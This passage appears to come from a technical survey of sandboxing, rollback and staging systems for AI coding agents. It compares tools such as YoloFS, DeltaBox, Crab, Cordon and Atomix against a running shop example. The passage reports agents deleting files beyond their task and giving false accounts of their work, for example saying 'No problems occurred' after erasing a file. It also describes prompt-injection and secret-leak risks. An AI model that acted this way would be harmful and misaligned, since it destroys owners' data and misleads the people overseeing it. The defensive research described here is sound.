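Users will switch off a safeguard that constantly interrupts them, so Zhong and colleagues gave the same five setups 112 routine tasks, each with a single file operation such as copying or deleting. The files were inside the project, outside it, or behind symbolic links. A program typed each request, approved every prompt, and chose "don't ask again" when it could.

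| Setup | Tasks completed | Tool calls per task | User interactions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.9 | 2.2 |

With YoloFS, Claude Code interrupted the user less than half as often and was no less successful. It never interrupted the user about files inside the project, compared with 0.8 times per task without YoloFS. Nearly all its requests concerned files outside the project, where asking the user is most useful.

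Codex interrupted the user just as rarely and completed every task, so avoiding interruptions doesn't require a write layer. Codex lets the agent write freely in the project and asks only when a command must run outside the sandbox. It needed more tool calls because it often had to run a command twice. The main difference is that Codex's sandbox keeps no earlier version to restore if a change inside the project turns out to be wrong.

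The comparison also favors YoloFS because the researchers counted an interaction only when the agent couldn't continue without the user, which leaves out the decision to commit at the end. If the user had reviewed each task separately, YoloFS would have needed about 1.4 interactions per task, more than Claude Code alone. Real sessions contain many operations, so one review would usually replace many requests. But the reduction depends on the session's length, and a longer session gives the user more to review.

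### Rolling back only when a command fails

If neither the agent nor the user reliably notices damage, software could undo commands automatically. Yan (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, describes a prototype that uses a simple rule to determine when to undo a command.

The prototype first sorts each command into one of three groups. It runs commands on a safe list, such as `ls`, without further checks. It blocks commands on a forbidden list, such as `rm -rf /`, which tries to delete everything on the computer. For anything else, it takes these steps:

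1. It copies the whole project folder.
2. It runs the command.
3. It checks the command's exit code, a number that a program returns when it ends. Zero normally means success.
4. If the code isn't zero, it restores the copy. If the code is zero, it deletes the copy and keeps the changes.

In Yan's tests, the prototype handled all 80 attempts correctly: 20 safe commands, 20 forbidden ones, 20 that failed and needed rolling back, and 20 valid changes. The agent used a very small language model with about 26 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but the result depended mainly on the prototype's rules.

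Because the prototype copied the project, installing a Python package took 6.51 seconds instead of 4.69 for a project of about 250 MB. Yan gives the overhead as 14.5%, but the extra 1.82 seconds is 39% of 4.69. The delay would grow with the project's size, whereas a copy-on-write layer copies only what changes.

The rule works well when a command fails halfway. A failed installation can leave a mixture of old and new files, and restoring the copy undoes the changes. But an exit code shows only whether the program reported an error. In step C, the build script deletes the shop's images and finishes normally, so its exit code is zero. The prototype would keep the deletion and discard the only copy of the images.

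Most of the damage in the 290 reports probably came from commands that succeeded in this sense. A command can succeed even if it deletes the home folder or overwrites a file with the wrong contents. The test with 20 failed commands couldn't reveal this problem, because it had no category for a harmful command that succeeds and isn't on the forbidden list. That list also filters commands by their text, so it has the weaknesses such filters showed in the reports.

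The rule can also discard useful work. A program that tests code usually returns a nonzero exit code when it finds a bug. If it has written a report on the bug, the rollback deletes the report.

It is therefore reasonable to roll back automatically after a failure, but success is a poor reason to delete the snapshot. YoloFS keeps snapshots until someone has checked the result, which uses some disk space but means the changes can still be rolled back.

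### Who notices the damage at the commit?

A write layer keeps the agent's mistakes out of the real files until the commit, but someone has to recognize them before then. Zhong and colleagues didn't test how well people do this. In the experiment with 11 commands, they counted the three accepted cases as "user-correctable" because a user could still have rejected the changes, but no user reviewed them.

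In the reports, 83% of users noticed the harm immediately, which gives some reason for optimism, but those users had missing files or broken programs to alert them. A write layer hides these signs because it leaves the real files unchanged. If the build script deletes the shop's images inside the layer, the website still shows every image, and the deletion appears only in the list of changes.

Once the owner commits, the layer applies the deletions to the real folder. The images disappear from the website, and the problem becomes obvious. In 10% of the reports, the user discovered the harm only later. Keeping the replaced and deleted files for some days after the commit would help such users get them back.

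Reviewing changes once at the end should reduce the fatigue that leads people to approve everything, but each decision then covers more changes. The final commit in the Linux kernel test contained more than 100,000 files. Nobody would read that whole list, so a harmful change to one file could easily go unnoticed. Users who get used to harmless commits may also start approving them without looking, as users did with individual commands.

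The agent's own summary is a poor substitute for the list. In 68% of the reports where the agent's reaction is known, it carried on as if nothing had happened, and in 11% it gave a false account. One agent reported "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. An agent that accepted the deletion of the source folder as part of a deployment would probably report that the deployment succeeded.

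Software can do some of the reviewing. A review tool could leave out files that a build can regenerate and list deletions and changes outside the project first. For the shop, it could show "40 images deleted by the build script" as one line before the new pages. Automatic checks can catch damage that someone has anticipated, such as a missing image or a price of zero. A second model could also read the changes, but it would have the same difficulty Claude Code had with the installer unless it was told which settings the owner wanted to keep.

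Often only the owner has that knowledge. The list can show that the script deleted 40 images, but the owner has to remember that next month's catalog needs them.

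## What does restoring the files leave unrestored on the same machine?

Suppose the shop owner remembers next month's catalog and returns the folder to its state before the price change. The images and the old prices come back. But the agent had also started a preview server for the website to check the new pages. That server read `prices.csv` into memory when it started, so it still shows the new prices.

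Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *DeltaBox* that restoring only the files leaves running programs with contents that are no longer on the disk, while restoring only the programs makes them continue from an old state with files that have since changed.

### Processes, databases, connections and scheduled jobs

A local database server can do more harm than the preview because it also writes to its files. It keeps recent data in memory and saves it periodically. If someone restores the files while the server is running, it may overwrite parts of them with newer data, leaving a mixture of the two states.

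A rollback can also miss the database altogether, because its files are often outside the project folder. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that updates records in a remote database and writes a local report of its changes. Undoing only the report leaves it inconsistent with the records. The same would happen with a database on the owner's computer if the write layer didn't cover it.

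Open connections depend on the memory of the programs at both ends. If the database server returns to its state at 10:00 and the website doesn't, the website may wait for a reply to a request that the restored server has no record of.

Scheduled jobs can repeat the damage. On Linux, the list of jobs is usually in a system folder. If the agent scheduled the build script to run every night, and the layer covers only the shop's folder, the job remains after the rollback and deletes the images again that night.

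Leftover processes can also block later work. In *Crab*, Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026) examined a run in which Claude Code had to start a virtual machine that accepted connections on port 6665. After a failed attempt, the old virtual machine kept the port occupied, and repeated `kill -9` commands didn't remove it. The agent spent almost a third of its time cleaning up after its mistakes. The researchers calculated that restoring the whole sandbox each time would have cut the run from 434 seconds to 307.

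### How many tasks depend on running programs?

Wu and colleagues also tested how much state an agent needs to continue after a crash. They recorded agents completing tasks from two benchmarks, replayed the recordings with one crash at a random point in each, and restored different parts of the sandbox. The table shows how many tasks still ended correctly.

| What the researchers restored | Claude Code on Terminal-Bench | iFlow on Terminal-Bench | SWE-agent on SWE-bench |
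|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 13% | 8% | 9% |
| Conversation and files | 28% | 42% | 100% |
| Conversation, files and processes (with Crab) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

SWE-bench grades a change to a project's code, so restoring the files is enough. Terminal-Bench checks the sandbox itself, where a task may require a running server. The shop's price change is closer to a SWE-bench task, but if an agent set up the website's server, the server's processes would have to be restored too.

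A crash stops every program, while an ordinary file rollback leaves them running with old data. The figures therefore show how often tasks depend on running programs, not how often a rollback goes wrong. Replay also repeats recorded actions, so it can't adapt to a missing server. A live model can, but in a smaller test with one, restoring the conversation and files worked in only 34% of tasks, compared with 48% in replay. The agent sometimes noticed that something was missing and tried to repair it, which took the run further off course.

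### The agent's context

The agent's context is the conversation that the harness sends to the model. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) calls this the "epistemic state" and distinguishes it from the "world state", which is what the agent has changed in its environment. A harness can always return the context to an earlier point by cutting off the later text, but it can restore the world only partly, to an extent that depends on what the agent did.

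A file rollback restores the files but leaves the agent's context unchanged. In the shop, the context would still show that the agent had updated `prices.csv` and built the new pages. The agent might then skip the price change as already done, or email customers a link to a page that no longer exists.

When the user changes the request partway through a task, Zhai and colleagues' program finds the earliest action with a lasting effect that conflicts with the new request. It undoes or offsets what it can from that point on, removes the same steps from the context and makes a new plan.

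After a rollback, Guo and colleagues' system, Planarian, keeps the agent's context and adds a notice that the rollback happened, a description of the restored state and the results of earlier attempts from that state. They argue that the old history alone can mislead the agent, but that deleting it loses evidence about what failed.

Whether to keep the agent's context depends on the reason for the rollback. If the owner has changed the request, the abandoned steps weren't necessarily mistakes, and removing them from the context loses little. If the build script deleted the images, an agent with no record of that may run the script again. But if a malicious instruction on a web page caused the damage, keeping the context also keeps the instruction. In that case, a harness could remove the text added after the restore point and add a short note about what went wrong.

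In Guo and colleagues' tests, an agent that could return to saved states scored 15 times as high in a Mario game as one that couldn't, and 1.4 times as high in Flappy Bird and a simplified Minecraft. But the tests didn't include an agent that could roll back without receiving the notice, so they don't show how much the notice helped.

The agent's context can also be older than the files. When the agent runs inside the sandbox, Crab avoids saving the agent's process after each turn (one exchange with the model and the tool calls that follow), because the process's memory changes almost every time. After a crash, an agent restored from turn 2 may find files from turn 3. If turn 3 raised every price by 10%, repeating that turn would raise them again. Crab logs the model's replies and uses the log to bring the agent up to date without repeating its actions.

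### Saving the whole environment

Restoring running programs along with files requires a copy of the programs' memory. CRIU, a Linux tool, can pause a group of processes, save their memory and file handles to disk, and rebuild the processes later. A virtual machine snapshot saves the entire virtual computer, including its kernel.

Saving all files and processes after every turn can slow an agent down. In Wu and colleagues' recordings from Terminal-Bench, the median turn lasted only 3.34 seconds. When 96 sandboxes shared one machine, saving this often made Claude Code's tasks take 3.78 times as long, because the sandboxes competed for the disk.

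#### DeltaBox

DeltaBox saves only what has changed. Dong and colleagues found that one step of a coding agent changed an average of 12.2% of the agent's process memory and about 0.005% of its files.

DeltaBox uses a modified OverlayFS for files. Ordinary OverlayFS fixes its stack of folder trees when it starts, so changing the stack requires unmounting it (disconnecting it from the system). That isn't possible while a program has files open, and restarting the agent's process to close them took between 0.4 and 17 seconds in the researchers' tests.

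DeltaBox can add a tree to the stack at each checkpoint while programs are running. To restore a checkpoint, it selects the trees that were in the stack at that checkpoint and adds an empty one for new changes.

After a restore, the handles of files that are already open still lead to the old stack. DeltaBox therefore numbers each version of the stack and checks whether the number has changed whenever a program uses an open file. If it has, DeltaBox looks the file up again in the current stack. If the file existed only in the discarded changes, the program can keep using a nameless copy, but the file doesn't reappear in the folder.

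For memory, DeltaBox relies on forking, the standard Unix way for a process to make a copy of itself. Forking is quick because the memory is copy-on-write. The process works like this:

1. The agent finishes an action and waits for the model's next reply.
2. The agent's process forks. DeltaBox freezes the copy as a template and freezes the current file changes.
3. CRIU saves the process to disk in the background, in case DeltaBox later removes the template to free memory.
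4. If the agent needs to go back, DeltaBox stops the current process, switches the files to the matching version and forks the template.
5. Once both the files and the process are ready, the new process continues from the point where the old one forked.

The order in which files and programs are restored matters because a restored program could otherwise start working on the wrong files. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) warns that saving more kinds of state doesn't by itself make recovery safe, since some systems restore each kind independently.

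The table shows the average times on coding tasks from SWE-bench.

| Operation | Time |
|---|---|
| Making a checkpoint | 10.83 ms |
| Switching the files back | 0.19 ms |
| Forking the template | 1.34 ms |
| Full restore from a template | 1.86 ms |
| Full restore from disk, with no template | 9.29 ms |

The agent didn't have to wait for checkpoints, because DeltaBox made them while the model was producing its reply. By comparison, E2B, a sandbox system that restores whole virtual machines, took 1,072 milliseconds to make a checkpoint and 425 to restore one. Part of the difference comes from DeltaBox's weaker separation, since it runs several attempts inside one virtual machine with a shared kernel, while E2B gives each attempt its own virtual machine.

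The fastest restore also works only for a process with a single thread (one sequence of instructions). If the agent has left a preview server running, DeltaBox must use CRIU's saved copy of the whole group of processes. The 9.29 milliseconds in the table come from the same coding tasks, so restoring a large server could take longer.

DeltaBox also doesn't restore the kernel or files outside the folder it manages. If the agent installed a program elsewhere in the sandbox, that program would remain after a rollback.

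#### Crab and TClone

Crab skips unnecessary checkpoints. After each turn, it checks which file changes remain, which processes have started or stopped, and whether any long-running process has changed its memory. It then saves the files, the processes, both or neither. A temporary process that has already ended doesn't trigger a checkpoint.

Between 70% and 87% of turns needed no checkpoint, depending on the agent. Crab missed no file or process change in 2,063 hand-labeled turns. Even with one crash per task, the agents finished within 1.9% of the time they took with no crashes or checkpoints.

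*TClone* (Huang, Asch and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that copies a whole working desktop, including open windows and the clipboard, for agents that use a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. The owner keeps one copy while the agent works in another, or in several at once. TClone rebuilds connections between programs on the same desktop but closes those to outside servers, because a server couldn't distinguish between the copies.

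| System | What it saves | Measured cost | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | Files in one managed folder and the agent's processes | 10.83 ms per checkpoint | Other files and the kernel |
| Crab | The sandbox's files, its processes, both or neither | Median 0.1 s per checkpoint, with 99% under about 1 s | The agent's current memory, if it runs in the sandbox |
| TClone | A desktop's programs, memory, files, windows and local connections | About 10 s and 9 GB of memory for 16 copies | Connections to outside servers |

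These times come from different machines and tasks, so they don't show which system is fastest. CRIU took more than 50 seconds to make the same 16 desktop copies and used about 14 GB. None of the three can undo what the agent has done through an outside service.

Crab's approach probably suits the shop best. Most of the agent's steps need only a file checkpoint or none at all, and Crab would still save the preview server when the server starts. DeltaBox's speed matters more for software that tries many approaches and constantly returns to earlier points.

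### Undo commands that leave something behind

Many undo methods work on one application at a time. Waghmare and Sufi tested several of them with small files and databases made for the purpose.

The Git command `git reset --soft` reverses a commit but keeps the user's files. In tests, it correctly undid an ordinary commit but did not fully undo one that completed a merge of two lines of work. Git keeps marker files while a merge is unfinished, and the reset didn't bring them back. The user's files looked right, but if the user committed again, Git would record an ordinary change with no link to the second line of work.

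SQLite left a less harmful residue. If an agent creates a table that numbers its rows automatically, SQLite may also create an internal table to track the numbering. Deleting the new table leaves the internal one behind, empty, so the database isn't exactly as it was, though most owners wouldn't mind.

Text typed into a web page may never have been in a file. If the agent closes the tab, recovery depends on the browser and the page. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into test pages, closed the tabs and reopened them with each browser's restore feature.

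| Where the draft was | Chromium 158 | Firefox 160 | Safari 18.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text box, not saved | Recovered | Recovered | Lost |
| Plain text box, saved by the page at every edit | Recovered | Recovered | Recovered |
| Plain text box, saved by the page only after the first edit | Recovered | Recovered | First edit only |
| Editor with formatting, not saved | Lost | Lost | Lost |

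Chromium and Firefox ran without a visible window, while Safari ran through its normal desktop interface, so the browsers themselves may not explain every difference. But all three lost the formatted draft. An agent shouldn't treat closing a tab as reversible unless it has confirmed that the page saves the draft.

### When someone has made changes since

While the agent's changes are still in a write layer, discarding them can't remove the owner's work, which is in the base. After a commit, or when an undo feature works directly on the real files, undoing the changes can also remove later work, because other people may have built on the changed version by the time someone notices the mistake.

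Waghmare and Sufi compared three ways to undo an agent's edit to a text file. The first restored the whole saved file. The second did so only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit. The third used a three-way merge, which Aegis OS uses for commits, to remove the agent's edit and try to keep everyone else's. Each method's result was the same across four versions of the file with different characters and line endings.

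| What happened after the agent's edit | Restore the whole file | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| Someone edited another paragraph | Later edit lost | Stopped, file left as it was | Agent's edit removed, later edit kept |
| Someone edited the same line | Later edit lost | Stopped, file left as it was | Stopped, file left as it was |

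Restoring the whole file always produced the exact original, so it erased the later work. If the owner had added a new product to `prices.csv` after the agent's price change, restoring the file would delete that product. The second method is safe but leaves the mistake for a person to fix. Merging is the most useful for text, although edits to separate lines can still depend on each other, as with the gift box and the candle.

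The same loss occurred in a database. An agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and the researchers undid the agent's action by deleting the table. This returned the database to its exact original state but also deleted the new row. A test that only compared the database before and after would have shown a perfect recovery.

The usual undo command in Git moves the branch back by one commit, which is correct if the agent's commit is the latest. When a colleague had committed after the agent, the command removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place, though the colleague's file was still on the disk.

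A more precise undo avoids some of these losses. When the agent changed a database row, Waghmare and Sufi saved the old value and wrote it back only if the row still held the agent's value. Later changes to that row or to other rows therefore survived.

These tests show that the losses can happen but don't measure how often. In each case, the later change was complete before the undo began. Waghmare and Sufi didn't test what happens if the owner saves the price list between the check and the restore, when even a careful method might overwrite the new version.

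Restoring a checkpoint of a whole computer is riskier because it includes more people's work. If the website takes orders on the same machine, restoring the machine to 10:00 removes all local records of orders placed since then. TClone avoids this during the task by giving the owner a separate desktop. When the owner accepts the agent's work, TClone can merge the files, but it can only replace a running program's memory. If the owner has an unsaved invoice open in a spreadsheet program, accepting the agent's version of that program would lose the invoice.

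## Can network calls and messages be held back until the work is approved?

Steps D and E of the price change take effect on other companies' computers, which even a copy of the owner's whole desktop does not include. An outside service creates the discount code, and a mail service delivers it to 200 customers.

When an agent writes to a file, the virtual layer also handles later reads of that file, so it can show the agent its changes. A network call goes to another computer, which replies based on its own records. If the layer holds the call back, the agent gets no reply, and it often needs one to continue. If the layer lets the call through, restoring the local files won't undo any changes the call made to the other computer's records.

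### The output commit problem

Engineers met a version of this problem long before AI agents, in groups of computers that recover from crashes by returning to saved states. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) explains how one computer's rollback can spread to others. Suppose a computer sends a message, crashes and returns to a state from before it sent the message. The receiver now has a message that the sender has no record of sending. The receiver must therefore roll back too, which may force a third computer to do the same, and sometimes the rollbacks continue until the computers are back at the start.

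Undoing a message works only if the computers involved can all return to an earlier state. A printer can't take back a character it has printed, and a cash machine can't recover money it has paid out. Before sending output to such a device, the system must ensure that it can recover the state that produced the output, whatever fails later. This is called the output commit problem, and solving it delays the output.

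Replies from outside can also be a problem, because the sender may be unable to repeat them. Elnozahy and colleagues describe a common solution, saving each incoming message before the program uses it. In the shop, the harness should save the discount code as soon as it arrives, since asking again might create a second code.

An agent's messages usually have to wait longer than those of a crash-proof system, which can release output once it can reproduce the state behind that output. An agent's state can be fully recoverable and still be wrong, so the emails in step E should wait until someone has approved the work. Holding back an outward action in this way is called staging.

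### How Alcatraz handled networks

Liang and colleagues identified three situations in which a program inside Alcatraz could use the network without changing anything outside:

- The service only answers queries, like an informational website or the system that looks up internet addresses. Alcatraz can let these requests through to chosen computers.
- The user can run the service in isolation as well. For example, the user starts a separate copy of a local database server inside a layer, and Alcatraz redirects the program's connections to it.
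- A proxy stands between the program and the service. It passes queries on but stores any changes until the commit.

Alcatraz supported queries and isolated servers, but not the proxy. An isolated server would suit a database on the shop's own computer, but the program and the server would have to commit together, which Alcatraz couldn't do. The owner also can't run a private copy of another company's discount service.

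The proxy has to make its stored changes look as if they have already happened. If a program makes a change and then queries it, the proxy should return what the real service would have returned. This can be simple for email, where the proxy accepts each message as a mail server would and delivers it at the commit. But Liang and colleagues acknowledge that this fails when the program expects a reply, because the recipient hasn't received the email yet.

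### A discount code that doesn't exist yet

Step D needs an immediate response. If the discount service chooses the code itself, there is no code to put in the emails until the service has handled the request, so the harness must invent a reply, release the call before approval, or stop.

An invented reply works for an email, because "queued" is true and is all the agent needs to know. But an invented discount code would be false, and the agent would copy it into 200 emails. It would be safer to give the agent a placeholder for the code. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes a system in which a tool call can refer to an earlier call's result as `$1`, so that several dependent calls can run in one turn. A staging layer could use the same kind of reference. At the commit, it would create the code first and then insert it in the emails. The owner would have to approve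 the emails before the code was filled in, and the agent couldn't check beforehand that the code gave the right discount.

Releasing the call makes sense if the shop can easily cancel the result. A code that no customer has seen does little harm, and the shop can delete it if the owner rejects the work. The harness could therefore let step D through and hold only the emails. This would be a mistake if the service automatically advertised new codes on the shop's website.

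Stopping a call means the agent waits until the owner approves it. *Small agents should know what their tools do* requires the user's confirmation before any destructive call. This is sensible for high-stakes actions, but requiring it for every call would bring back the constant approval requests that people stop reading.

The shop's practical choice is to release step D and stage step E, as long as the code stays private in the meantime.

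### Requests that only read

A query can do harm even if it changes nothing at the other end, because it sends information out. Alcatraz's first situation assumes that such queries are harmless. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that opening a link sends the website the full address requested, and websites commonly log these addresses. If the shop's agent requested an address that ended with the secret key from step A, the website's operator could find the key in the log.

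Liang and colleagues designed Alcatraz to protect the computer from changes, not to keep its data confidential. Staging requests for later approval also does little to prevent leaks, because an agent that asks for a web page needs it now, so something has to decide on each request immediately. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes a check called Safe Url, which detects when a request would send information from the conversation to a third party. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to try another way.

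### Cordon

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a transactional runtime for agents, also called Cordon. The runtime combines a write layer with staging and records what each message was derived from.

The researchers describe an agent that investigates an outage. It reads logs that contain a secret key, summarizes them, writes a note on how to fix the problem and prepares a Slack message for the engineers on call. Each step is reasonable, so a check on individual tool calls would probably approve them all. But the message would leak any part of the key that ended up in the summary.

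Cordon treats the whole task as one transaction. It intercepts each tool call before the tool runs and handles the results as follows:

1. It makes file changes in a shadow copy, which serves as its write layer.
2. It puts outward actions, such as messages, in an outbox. Each entry records the destination, the content, the agent's permission and whether Cordon has released the action.
3. It gives every result an identifier and records a link whenever a later result, file change or message depends on it. In the example, the links lead from the log to the summary and from the summary to the Slack message.
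4. It checks the files, the outbox and the links together, then commits or aborts the task.

Chen and colleagues write the commit condition like this:

commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, C<sub>t</sub>) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D)

Here T is the task, E is its set of outward actions, and W and D are its file writes and deletions. C<sub>t</sub> is the set of constraints at time t, which are the user's current intent, the agent's permissions and the system's policy. Cordon may commit only if the task meets the current constraints, every outward action is still in the outbox, and Cordon can still undo every file change. If the shop owner withdraws permission to email customers while the agent is working, the emails don't go out.

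One constraint forbids any chain of links from a secret to an unauthorized destination. Another stops untrusted text, such as a web page, from justifying a change to a sensitive file unless the task passes validation. A person's approval covers only one action, one destination and a limited time.

In the shop, the agent may need to send the key from step A to the discount service to prove that the request comes from the shop, but the key must not reach customers. A filter that searches outgoing emails for the key would miss an encoded copy, though the recorded links could still lead from the email back to the settings file.

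It is hard to know which links to record. When a command copies one file into another, the link is clear. But a language model has its whole context available when it writes an email, and the harness can't detect which parts influenced a sentence. If a layer linked each email to everything the agent had read, it would flag step E because of step A, even if the emails contained only the discount code. If it recorded only obvious copying, it could miss a reworded secret.

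#### Releasing the outbox

Cordon can apply a task's file changes as a unit, but it can't do the same for messages to different services. It first saves a list of everything it is about to commit, then handles the files and the outbox separately.

If the computer crashes after Cordon sends an email but before it records the send, resending the email might give the customer a duplicate. Each outbox entry has an idempotency key, a unique label that helps prevent the same action from happening twice. Cordon resends an action only if it has evidence that the earlier attempt didn't finish. Otherwise, it records the uncertainty so that someone can investigate or compensate for the action.

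*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) takes a similar approach, saving a record of each outside call before making it. If a crash leaves the outcome unknown, the system doesn't blindly repeat the call. It can request a receipt from the service if the service supports this.

Cordon's outbox works only with tools that describe their effects. A shell script could send email with its own code, so Cordon runs commands without network access by default. If a tool needs the network, Cordon routes its traffic through a proxy that allows only listed destinations and records what goes out. Unlike staging, recording doesn't hold a request back, so the receiving computer may act on it before the work is approved.

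#### Forty-five risky tasks

Chen and colleagues built 45 tasks that each included a harmful action by combining nine types of existing defense with five types of risk: changing sensitive files directly, changing them through a command, sending out a secret, using a command to send out something derived from a secret, and deleting many files at once.

| Setup | Stopped before commit | Noticed only afterwards | Missed |
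|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| Adapted versions of existing defenses | 14 | 5 | 26 |
| Cordon | 45 | 0 | 0 |

In one task, a routine helper command secretly added a line to a file that controls remote logins. A check of the command's description found nothing unusual, but Cordon detected the change in its shadow copy and blocked it. In another, a cleanup command deleted many files in a folder where it had permission to work. Cordon stopped the command because it exceeded a set limit on deletions.

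The examples show why it helps to examine the effects of a whole task, but the perfect score is weak evidence about attacks in general because the researchers designed the tasks around the kinds of risk that Cordon checks for. They also compared Cordon with their own adaptations of existing defenses, not with complete products. Because each task paired one type of defense with one risk, the score of 14 doesn't measure how well several defenses would work together, which is how a company would normally use them.

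A system that blocked everything would also have stopped all 45 harmful actions, so the researchers used harmless tasks from two existing benchmarks to check that Cordon still let agents work. On τ-bench, which tests agents that deal with users and tools, the success rate was 90.0% with Cordon and 87.5% without it. On Terminal-Bench, it was 100% in both cases. These scores show that Cordon doesn't block everything, but they don't show how often it would ask an owner to approve a harmless message.

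On the 45 risky tasks, the average run took 25.55 seconds without Cordon and 31.35 seconds with Cordon when the user approved every request. When the user rejected risky actions, the average fell to 23.64 seconds, largely because some runs ended early, so the drop doesn't show that Cordon would speed up ordinary work.

The researchers also tested rollback on five scripted mistakes, with 15 trials in all. The table compares Cordon with Git commands.

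| Method | Median rollback time | Median number of leftover differences | Trials where work could continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 4.17 ms | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| Git restore | 10.99 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset | 12.27 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset and clean | 21.74 ms | 0 | 12 of 15 |

Even the most thorough Git method failed when the mistake had changed a file's permissions. Cordon's rollback was fast partly because Cordon did more work in advance. Total recovery, including the failed step and the check that work could continue, took 179 milliseconds with Cordon and 100 to 111 with Git. Cordon can't roll back a message it has already released.

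### Atomix

Cordon holds back outward actions until the task commits, so step D's discount code wouldn't exist while the agent was writing the emails. Atomix (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) releases some actions earlier, depending on whether it can undo them.

| Type of action | When the agent requests it | At the commit | If the work fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, such as a refundable booking | Atomix carries it out | Atomix accepts it as final | Atomix tries to reverse it |
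| Easy to postpone, such as some local file changes | Atomix stores it | Atomix carries it out | Atomix discards it |
| Irreversible, such as an email | Atomix holds it and replies that it is queued | Atomix carries it out | Atomix discards it |

In the researchers' example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails a confirmation. Atomix holds the email but makes the bookings immediately, so the agent receives real confirmations. If a booking fails, Atomix cancels the others and discards the email.

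This approach suits the shop because Atomix could create the discount code in step D, give it to the agent and hold the emails in step E. But outsiders can see a reversible action before anyone has approved the work. If the agent books a hotel room, other guests can't book it until Atomix cancels the booking, and the hotel may charge a cancellation fee.

#### When the emails go out

Atomix numbers each transaction and tracks the resources it reads or changes, such as a file or a customer's order. Before a commit, the harness must declare the transaction complete, so that nothing can join it later. Atomix then applies this rule to every resource r that transaction T uses:

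frontier(r) ≥ e(T)

Here e(T) is the transaction's number, and the frontier shows how far earlier work on the resource has progressed. For example, the frontier reaches 8 only when every transaction numbered below 8 that uses the resource has finished.

Suppose transaction 7 updates `prices.csv`, while transaction 8 reads the file and prepares emails that quote the prices. Atomix holds the emails until transaction 7 has finished. If transaction 7 changed the file after transaction 8 read it, Atomix discards the emails and retries the work with the new prices. This check is similar to Alcatraz's timestamp test, but it prevents outdated messages as well as outdated files.

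The rule ensures that the work is complete and up to date, but not that it is correct. In one test, Atomix committed all 22 deliberately invalid transactions. With a content check added before the commit, it committed none of them. The owner's approval could serve as such a check.

#### Emails that should never leave

Mohammadi and colleagues tested Atomix on 500 messages that it should have discarded, for example because the work behind them had failed, become outdated or been rejected in favor of another attempt. Atomix released none of them. It also delivered every message in a comparison group of 500 that should have gone out.

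A method that acts first and compensates later released 400 of the 500 unwanted messages. Another, which returns to a checkpoint and repeats the work, released 200, because repeating a call can send the message again. The checkpoint method was about as good as Atomix at finishing tasks when tools failed, so a system that recovers its own work well can still send unwanted messages.

Two other methods also released no unwanted messages, but Atomix needed less code for each tool, about 17 lines compared with 30 or 50.

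This depends on someone labeling each tool correctly. When the researchers labeled irreversible actions as reversible, Atomix released 300 of the 500 unwanted messages. Developers may well make such mistakes, since Waghmare and Sufi's ratings of tools often differed from those they derived from the tools' own hints.

Atomix also can't release several irreversible actions as a single unit. If the mail service failed permanently after the first 120 emails in step E, the other 80 customers wouldn't get the discount code. Atomix would record which emails had gone out, but only the services themselves could offer a way to send everything or nothing.

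### Services that can hold a change themselves

Some services can hold a change until someone accepts it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, use this ability in EffectMatch, a system that compares the results of an agent's action with what the user approved. They divide services into three groups:

| What the service allows | When EffectMatch can check the result |
|---|---|
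| It can hold a change for inspection, as with a database transaction or a draft | Before the change takes effect |
| It can't hold changes, but EffectMatch controls every request and can prevent duplicates | Afterwards, though EffectMatch controls the request beforehand |
| It offers neither form of control | Afterwards, using whatever evidence is available |

In EffectMatch's main example, a user approves marking an invoice as paid, but the database automatically creates a notification whenever an invoice changes. EffectMatch runs the command inside an open database transaction, where it can detect both changes before they become permanent. It cancels both because the user didn't approve the notification.

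This avoids having to invent a reply, because the database carries out the command and returns real results. In tests on three database tasks with deliberately introduced extra changes, missing rows and wrong values, EffectMatch rejected all 27 faulty results and accepted all 9 correct ones. Ordinary transactions accepted all 36, because no command had reported an error.

In a larger test with 206 business tasks, EffectMatch again accepted every correct run and no incorrect ones. But it had the results of earlier correct runs to compare against. In practice, someone has to specify the right outcome in advance, which is harder for an open-ended request than for marking one invoice as paid.

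Holding a database transaction open can make other users wait, as with TxOS. EffectMatch locks the relevant tables until it commits or cancels the change, so a slow review by the owner could stop customers from placing orders. The method is better suited to quick automatic checks.

Drafts avoid this problem. If the shop's mail service supports them, the agent could save the 200 emails as drafts for the owner to read and send in an ordinary mail program. Similarly, if the discount service can create an inactive code, the agent could get the real code in step D without making it usable, and the owner would activate it before sending the emails.

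### Working on a copy of the service

An agent can also work on a copy of a remote database. *BranchBench* (2026) defines a database branch as a separate, changeable version that shares as much unchanged data as possible with the original. Like a copy-on-write layer for files, a branch lets the agent get real answers to its queries without changing the live records.

*Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025) reports that agents on the database service Neon created 20 times as many branches as humans and performed 50 times as many rollbacks. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) says that developers usually keep a few long-lived branches, while an agent searching for a solution may need hundreds or thousands. Existing designs reached their limits in the *BranchBench* tests.

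The owner still has to merge the branch to keep the changes. Customers may have placed orders in the live database since the agent's branch began, so the owner faces the same conflicts as with files.

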